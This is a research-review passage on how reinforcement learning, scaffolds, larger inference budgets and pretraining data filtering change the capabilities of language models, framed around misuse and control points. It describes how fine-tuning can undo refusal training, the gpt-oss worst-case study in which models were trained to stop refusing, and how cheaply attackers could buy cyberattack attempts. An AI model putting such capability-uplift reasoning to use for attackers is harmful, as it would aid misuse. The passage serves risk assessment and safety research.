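DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case, because the company applied only RL to its base model. Over 8,000 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 10 percent to 71 percent. The RL used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, a much larger share than any technique in the 2023 survey, but pretraining the same model for a fifth longer could not have produced such a large gain.

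### Improving someone else's model in 2026

More recent evidence comes from the coding company Cursor, which builds its own models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then ran RL on realistic programming tasks in the same software its customers use. The table compares the resulting model with Kimi K2.5, with all scores in percent.

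| | Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs in several programming languages, the gain nearly disappears when Moonshot's figure is used for the original model. Some of the gain from Cursor's training probably came from fitting the model better to Cursor's own scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the gain is about 11 to 14 points whichever figure is used for the original model. The biggest gain is on CursorBench, whose tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers and most resemble the training tasks.

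Further training drew more capability from the same base model. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announcement describes a successor built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, with more training and harder RL environments. According to *Model Drop*, a newsletter post about the release, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and the new model scored 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Those scores were within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 13 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. Cursor therefore came close to the frontier in coding by twice improving an open-weight model that it had not pretrained. Coding tasks are plentiful and easy to grade, so these results are weak evidence about fields without those advantages.

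### Does RL teach, or only bring out?

Most of the evidence on whether RL teaches a model anything new comes from pass@k scores. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while an RL-trained version always solves 40 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40 percent and the base model about 1 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 40 percent, but the base model solves about 92 percent at least once.

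Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, RL raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

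Other experiments support the view that the base model already has most of the ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. Much of the benefit of short RL runs came from formatting answers correctly, and longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.

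The clearest evidence that RL may need to change little comes from an experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They had a base model answer 120 AIME problems, but substituted the choice of its RL-trained version wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which happened at about 4 percent of positions. This hybrid solved 18.4 percent of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 10.0 percent for the base model alone and 19.3 percent for the RL-trained model. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's habitual opening, raised its score to 13.2 percent, about a third of the gain from RL. Inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule did not reproduce the rest of the gain, and neither did a sampling method that favours answers to which the base model already gives high probability. Someone with only the base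 weights could therefore get part of the benefit without any training, but would need to do some RL to get most of it.

### When RL does go further

Ordinary RL cannot learn from problems that the model never solves, and the formula behind GRPO, a common method, shows why. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training adjusts the weights according to each attempt's advantage,

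$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar{r}$ the group average, $\sigma_r$ the spread of scores within the group and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. With a success rate of one in a thousand and 16 attempts per problem, this happens more than 98 percent of the time.

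Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around the problem by combining RL with worked solutions from a teacher. They gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find the edge of its ability, fine-tuned it on solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and then ran ordinary RL. They did this three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points for RL alone. Yue and colleagues had also found that distillation from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve. In the newer result, strikingly few demonstrations were enough, about 60 per model if each round used new ones.

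Cursor reports an expansion without mentioning any such teacher. During Composer 2's RL, both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose on tasks kept out of training. Cursor concludes that RL improved the model's coverage of correct solutions as well as its reliability. This is the most relevant evidence for current practice, since the model has about a trillion weights (32 billion active at a time) and the tasks require long sequences of actions. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that larger-scale RL and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. But some of the gain could come from learning to use Cursor's particular tools, which would help on every attempt without requiring any new programming skill. Settling this would require giving the starting model hundreds of attempts at the same tasks.

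Chess allows a closer look, because there are few legal moves and researchers can calculate how likely the model is to choose each one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied small models that were pretrained on human games, fine-tuned on examples of searching through possible continuations, and then trained with RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three. It also reinforced wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, which helps explain why the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest models while single-attempt scores kept rising.

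Lifting a move from below 5 percent into the top three is somewhere between teaching the model a new ability and bringing out one it already had. The model could already produce the move, but a user who asked once would almost never have seen it. How much this matters to an attacker depends on how easily they can tell whether an attempt worked. Someone who can test cyberattacks on a copy of the target can run a base model hundreds of times and keep whatever works, so a 1 percent success rate may be enough. Someone following a laboratory protocol cannot try 256 versions at reasonable cost, so a reliable model is far more useful to them than an unreliable one. But RL is also hardest where checking an answer requires an experiment.

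Each account of RL points to a different control:

- If RL mainly makes existing abilities reliable, a developer that guards its finished model closely but leaves earlier checkpoints on a less secure server has left most of the capability exposed. Evaluators should also give a model many attempts before concluding that it lacks a dangerous skill.
- If a few dozen demonstrations can extend a model's abilities, access to a stronger model's answers matters as well. Limits on the number of requests would not help much, because 60 worked solutions look like an afternoon's ordinary use. The developer would have to recognise what the questions were about.
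- If long RL runs in realistic environments create new abilities, those runs become a possible chokepoint of their own. Cursor's used chips in three regions and a system able to manage hundreds of thousands of simulated computers per cluster, which is not something a small group could easily assemble or hide.

The most extensive evidence supports the view that post-training makes existing abilities reliable, though it comes mostly from models with 32 billion weights or fewer and from mathematics problems with short answers. Fewer experiments suggest that post-training adds new abilities, but one of them resembles what leading developers now do. It would be unwise to assume that withholding RL resources keeps a capability out of reach, or that a thief with those resources could not make a stolen model more capable.

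### How far pretraining still sets the limit

Even if RL does create new abilities, it works better with a better base model. In the chess experiments, models with lower error in predicting human moves after pretraining tended to score higher on puzzles after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The researchers found the same pattern in a billion-weight language model they trained on mathematical text. Cursor found something similar when it gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by identical RL. The better the model predicted code before RL, the higher it scored afterwards.

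These are controlled experiments, mostly on small models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead studied about 7,000 models that developers had released between 2022 and 2026, using many different post-training methods. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2 percent of post-trained models exceed. This score is a practical ceiling on what post-training had achieved with that amount of pretraining.

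At $10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly the size of Olmo 3's pretraining run, the estimated ceilings were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning through long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

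To test whether the ceilings last, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, between 96 and 100 percent of the newer models stayed under the old ceiling. The earlier ceilings also mostly held for 2,400 more models, some released as late as March 2026, despite another year of work on post-training. The main exception was mathematics, where the ceiling kept rising.

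Post-training evidently adds much more to reasoning and instruction-following than to knowledge. For models with 13 billion weights, the estimated ceiling on MATH Level 5 rose from 3 percent to 94 percent over the period. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, it reached only 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Before post-training, models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following.

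Post-training does not account for all of the rise in mathematics, however. The figures for 13-billion-weight models hold size constant but not pretraining compute, and developers have been training small models on more and better text. The ceilings also reflect only what people have done so far, with mostly open-weight models, and the researchers acknowledge that a new method could raise them. Anyone who used such a ceiling to decide that a model is too small to be dangerous would be assuming that nobody will find such a method.

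How well pretraining works as a chokepoint therefore depends more on the kind of capability than on the average gain. Limits on pretraining should work best for dangerous skills that depend on broad, detailed knowledge, as much of biology seems to. They should work less well for skills that require long reasoning and have a clear test of success, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, because an attacker with a fairly modest base model can make up more of the difference through RL. None of the six benchmarks measures either skill directly, so this is an extrapolation from science questions and mathematics problems.

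## How much do tools, scaffolds and extra inference compute add?

An attacker can also improve a model without training it, by writing better software around it or by paying for it to work longer on each task. These methods don't need a training cluster, and they work through a developer's ordinary service as well as on stolen weights. Larger gains from them make limits on training less effective.

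### How a scaffold works

Davidson and colleagues point out that a bare language model is poorly suited to work that involves many subtasks, trial and error, or memory over a long period. A scaffold is software that addresses this by calling the model repeatedly. Each time, it sends the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

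Researchers call this simple loop ReAct. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, uses both ReAct and a more complicated scaffold called Triframe. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) explains the difference. Before every Triframe action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The software then executes only the highest-rated action. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is closer to ReAct but has a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but it can start extra agents to search through code or plan the next steps.

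On a long task, the record of the work eventually becomes too long for the model to read at once. Many scaffolds then use compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary the model writes. Scaffolds can also let the model check its work, for example by running a program it has just written. Goemans and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the software's maker). Big Sleep gave a model a code browser and a debugger, so the model could test a suspected flaw instead of guessing.

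### Longer attempts and more attempts

There are two ways to use more inference compute on a task. One is to let the model work longer on a single attempt, so that it can reason further, try things and correct its mistakes. The other is to run many separate attempts and keep the best.

Running a model several times is only useful if someone can pick out the good attempts. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, combined three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra by consensus or majority vote. This tripled token use and changed the average score by half a point at most. Using the answer key to choose the best of the three runs added 4.5 points. Longer reasoning did not help on this test.

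In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, both approaches produced large gains. An agent scaffold called LATS, which searched through possible programs and tested them, allowed GPT-3.5 to beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on short programming problems. GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much compute to train, so the scaffold improved performance more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. Another technique generated 100 answers and chose the best using a verifier, a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge whether an answer is correct. This improved performance on a mathematics test more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but it cost about 200 times as much to run. Training the verifier took only about 0.05 percent of the pretraining compute.

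These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, and they leave out some of the most striking results. For example, the survey gives no compute equivalent for an agent that synthesised chemicals with a liquid-handling robot, because a model without tools cannot do that at all.

### Same model, different scaffold

METR found no statistically significant difference between specialised coding agents and its own general scaffolds. It compared them by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and METR's ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and METR's Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of random resamples of the data, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. One possible reason the specialised agents did no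 better is that companies design them for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering the user more help, though there was no user.

Other tests show larger differences. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 14 for Claude Opus 4.7. The Opus gap grew to 28 points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault.

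The scaffold's design probably contributes less than those 28 points. The basic ReAct scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tool. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a separate planning step may help less when a model already plans while reasoning.

Scaffolds that produce similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that, for the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. Scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its overall score, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). An attacker may care about only one task, so a safety test that uses a single scaffold could miss a dangerous success even if its average score is accurate.

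### Do better models still need scaffolds?

Older models seem to have depended more on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects coding results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. The second range mixes two models, and high scores have less room to vary. Still, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in one scaffold added 24 points, more than the 20-point gap between the older model's best and worst scaffolds.

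Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but found no such pattern. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. Goemans and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings by arguing that simple aids become less useful as models improve, while complicated systems with many steps and tools can become more useful, because only a good model can make them work. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. METR's results don't support the idea that elaborate scaffolds reliably help strong models, and Starace's support it only with the caveats above.

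Later training also absorbs some of the gains. In 2022, showing a model a few examples of step-by-step reasoning improved its results on several tests by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Only a year later, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models. RL has trained today's reasoning models to work step by step without such examples. Cursor does something similar for tool use by running RL inside its own product's scaffold. Rules about particular scaffolds would therefore soon be out of date. Once a method works well, developers have a good reason to train the next model on it, and anyone who gets that model's weights also gets the benefit.

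### Same model, larger budget

The most thorough tests of larger inference budgets come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all in the same simple ReAct scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with far more tokens than usual and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. In half the attempts, the model got automatic feedback on whether each submission was correct.

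The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token budget. The last column compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that use the same number of tokens in total.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Raised to | Gain in points | Solved in one long attempt / any of ten short ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% / 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% / 61% |
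| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% / 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% / 70% |
| HealthBench Hard (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% / 78% |

The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely improved single attempts, even though the usual budget is tiny. The high HealthBench figure for ten attempts counts any answer that scores above the median as a success, but a user would still have to know which of the ten answers to trust.

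On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the model's success rate by 9 points without feedback and by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct. An attacker who can test an exploit gets this kind of feedback automatically.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the test had only twelve problems. Better models seem to make more use of a long attempt, as one would expect if training teaches them to correct their own mistakes.

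The gains in cybersecurity are particularly large. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks solved. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

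AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect as a time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier model's horizon from about 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The second model could handle longer tasks with the large budget than the frontier model could with the small one. When both had the same budget, the frontier model's lead grew from about 80 minutes with the small budget to 10 hours with the large one. Extra inference compute can make up for a weaker model only if the stronger one runs on a smaller budget.

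At still larger budgets, agents can complete whole projects. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether models can rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 almost perfectly reproduced a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI thinks this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The programs are open source, so the model may have seen the originals in training, although it also succeeded on several that passed a check for memorisation.

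### Trading inference for training

Philosopher Toby Ord gives a rough exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. According to Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. If a tenfold increase in inference is worth a factor of $g$ in training compute, then an increase by a factor of $I$ is worth about

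$$g^{\log_{10} I}$$

With $g$ between 3 and 10, a hundredfold increase in inference has the same effect as multiplying training by 9 to 100. The two estimates from 2023 are consistent with this range of $g$. The formula gives a training multiplier of 8 to 80 for the agent scaffold, compared with an estimate of more than 10, and about 12 to 200 for the verifier, compared with an estimate of more than 26. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord cites two estimates that equate a 1,000-fold increase in inference with a 100-fold increase in training, which makes $g$ about 4.6.

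The formula can't safely be extended very far. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers Ord by pointing to diminishing returns and a plateau after a certain number of tokens. MIRI sees this as a reason to think that limits on training compute will remain useful. But the plateau depends on the task. In McFadyen and colleagues' results, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, while none of the ten models tested on short hacking challenges had levelled off at 50 million.

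Small or lagging models have sometimes caught up with stronger ones by using more inference compute. Goemans and colleagues mention a method of repeatedly combining answers that let a Qwen model with 4 billion weights match OpenAI's larger o3-mini. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These results cover only some benchmarks, so they don't show that a small model can do everything a large one can.

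### How much recent progress came from longer reasoning?

Ho and Berg attributed about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to longer thinking. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compares the same two models and attributes most of the gain to longer thinking, again assuming that the starting point was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Suppose the older model scores $s_0$ using $t_0$ tokens, and the reasoning model would score $f(t)$ using $t$ tokens. If the reasoning model normally uses $t_1$ tokens, its total improvement is

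$$f(t_1)-s_0 = [f(t_0)-s_0] + [f(t_1)-f(t_0)]$$

The first bracket, which Ord calls the RL boost, is the gain from RL at the older model's output length. The second is the gain from longer output. Ord estimates $f$ by drawing a line through the reasoning model's scores at different output lengths and reading off the line's value at the older model's length.

| Test | RL boost, points | Gain from longer reasoning, points | Share from longer reasoning |
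|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares are higher than Ho and Berg's mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as its predecessor even with its thinking mode off. Ho and Berg noted this as a source of uncertainty, and Ord's method corrects for it.

Ord's arithmetic seems right, but training was still important, because the older model could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively, and Ord agrees that RL taught the newer one to do so. The split also comes from only one pair of models. It does explain why the weights of a finished reasoning model are so useful to an attacker, who only has to pay for the longer reasoning on each task because somebody else has already paid for the training that makes it work.

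Ord also thinks RL gives poor returns. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 showed scores on the AIME mathematics competition rising from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times more inference, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times more RL. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference. His preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* concludes that such increases will soon be impractical and that most further gains from RL will require ever more reasoning tokens.

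Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that spending more on inference often seems more efficient than spending more on RL. But it doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which depends on a few points from a chart with no numbers on its compute axis. A better RL method can also more than double the slope, at least in smaller experiments.

Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of any given capability soon falls. Reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025, but about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year across tasks. Its earlier work gave a range of 9- to 900-fold, but Epoch AI considers that poor evidence here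 because the earlier work did not account for reasoning models. Even 5- to 10-fold may be too optimistic, since cheap distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

Costs have also risen partly because the tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because a task would take a person longer from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Compared with paying a person, $251 for weeks of programming is cheap, even if it uses many tokens.

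Ord and Epoch AI are partly talking about different things. Existing capabilities get cheaper over time, but the hardest tasks at any given time can still be expensive. METR (2026) points out that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. Both trends are a concern for misuse, because a well-funded group can pay for the longest reasoning now, and a poorer one can wait a year or two for prices to fall.

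### Why a few hard tasks are cheap

A developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. If training cost $50 million, a new run with ten times as much compute would cost about $500 million. At Ord's rate of 1,000 times as much inference for 100 times as much training, getting the same improvement without a new run would take about 32 times as much inference, raising the cost of a $1.50 task to about $47. The new run becomes cheaper only after about 11 million tasks. For 100 tasks, the extra inference would cost less than $5,000. The break-even point is probably higher than 11 million, because a model trained with more compute is usually larger and costs more to run.

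Chips limit large providers too. As Ord notes, if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same data centre can do only a hundredth as many tasks at once. A provider with millions of users therefore has to ration long reasoning or charge more for it. A small group can use 1,000 times as much inference on one difficult problem and the lowest-compute setting for everything else.

The sums needed for cyberattacks are already small. If a run costs $10 and works 5 percent of the time, each success costs $200 on average. The attacker described in the EU's Code of Practice, who has a million euros, could pay for roughly 100,000 such runs. The same money buys less in biology, where answers are harder to check.

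## Can a dangerous capability be left out at pretraining?

Controls on pretraining usually limit the size of the run, but a developer can also limit what the model learns. If the training data contain nothing about making viruses more dangerous, the model may lack that knowledge but be just as capable in other subjects. This matters most once outsiders have the weights, through an open release or theft, because the developer can no longer block their requests.

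### How filtering works

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so software has to select which documents to leave out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this in two steps. The first step used a list of technical terms taken from about 15,000 papers on risky areas of biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second step, a small classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) checked the rest, and those it labeled dangerous were removed. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

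The team pretrained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Building and running the filter added 0.6 to 0.8 percent to the training compute. The filtering itself took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost around $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The table compares the unfiltered model with four filtered ones. Guessing would score 25 percent on the two biology tests.

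| | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge related to bioweapons, multiple choice | 43% | 34–37% |
| The same, with the model rating each answer separately | 36% | 24–27% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56% | 56–58% |

The omission lasted through fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text. Refusal training and unlearning (an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model) are far less durable, because fine-tuning can undo them with little compute.

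The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the models did well when the prompt included an abstract that contained the answer. An AI agent with a search tool could therefore find much of what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people could use the same search tool themselves, so the model would add little. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but a weaker one for a task that requires combining dozens of papers, where a capable model would save a novice the most work.

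An Anthropic experiment had a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33 percent reduction in harmful knowledge, with no significant loss elsewhere. Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent on a test where guessing scores 25, so the model lost about a third of the 8.7 points it had above chance. The results also depended heavily on the classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six methods at recognising dangerous documents in a synthetic test, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. When the team used it as a second filter after a smaller model, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

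### Does filtering still work on larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering has a larger effect as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a useful page with one medical paragraph could stay in the data. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering slightly weakened the models in biology, the nearest subject, but had no noticeable effect on less related subjects.

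Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject, though some researchers had worried that a model's ignorance would make this harder. After the same refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one. Models trained with document filtering did worse, and often refused harmless questions too.

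Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the sensitive subjects. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which any text can teach, while larger ones learn more that is specific to each subject. Frontier models have far more than 5 billion weights, so the trend may not continue at their scale.

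Their paper also proposes an alternative to filtering. During training, text on each sensitive subject updates a small separate module, which the developer can later switch off. A company could then use one model to offer virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else. Filtering would have required five training runs to produce the five versions in their experiment. The modules also work better than filtering when labels are incomplete. When half the data had no label, the filtered model did as well on the excluded subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training. The modular model did only as well as one that had completed 60 percent. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method when labels contain errors. However, a thief who copied the complete weights would get all the modules.

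It is hard to tell how thoroughly commercial developers filter their pretraining data. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes supplying frontier laboratories with datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). At least one recent model, Beam, had only a basic filter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its developers removed personal data and sexually explicit or similar material, but postponed detection tailored to individual harms.

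### How far could outsiders improve gpt-oss?

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, good RL software and millions of dollars to spend on chips, but without the means to pretrain such a model. They then used OpenAI's own RL system to train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as this attacker might. They trained one version to answer biology questions with a web browser and another on problems from hacking competitions. Both versions also stopped refusing dangerous requests.

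The team compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Much of the improvement came from the browser and from the model no longer refusing requests. In cybersecurity, training made almost no difference. The model still trailed o3, and none of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's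 safety advisers concluded the model had not reached the High level in either field.

This was a serious attempt to measure what outsiders could achieve, but such a test can only give a lower bound. The comparison probably understates what other open-weight models can do, since they got no similar fine-tuning, so gpt-oss may have added even less to what was already available. The cybersecurity result is more doubtful because the training set had only 264 problems, and later results from Cursor and AISI suggest that more tasks and larger token budgets could have produced bigger gains. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple scaffolds among the reasons they may have underestimated the risk.

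OpenAI removed hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on the full amount of that biology data, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving the data for a subject apparently leaves a model with most of what it would have learned. Wallace and colleagues did not try the more useful experiment of training gpt-oss further on the documents the filter had removed, though they acknowledge that this might have added to its abilities.

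### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

Biology is a good candidate for filtering because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this explains why their filtering worked, whereas filtering out toxic text had sometimes made models easier to manipulate. A model doesn't need specialist knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

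Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. A model that can find bugs to fix can also find bugs to exploit, and it learns both from ordinary code. Roland and colleagues filtered out research papers on cybersecurity and measured how well the model predicted other such papers. But their models still trained on a large collection of code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filtering made them worse at finding flaws. They also warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate skills that overlap heavily.

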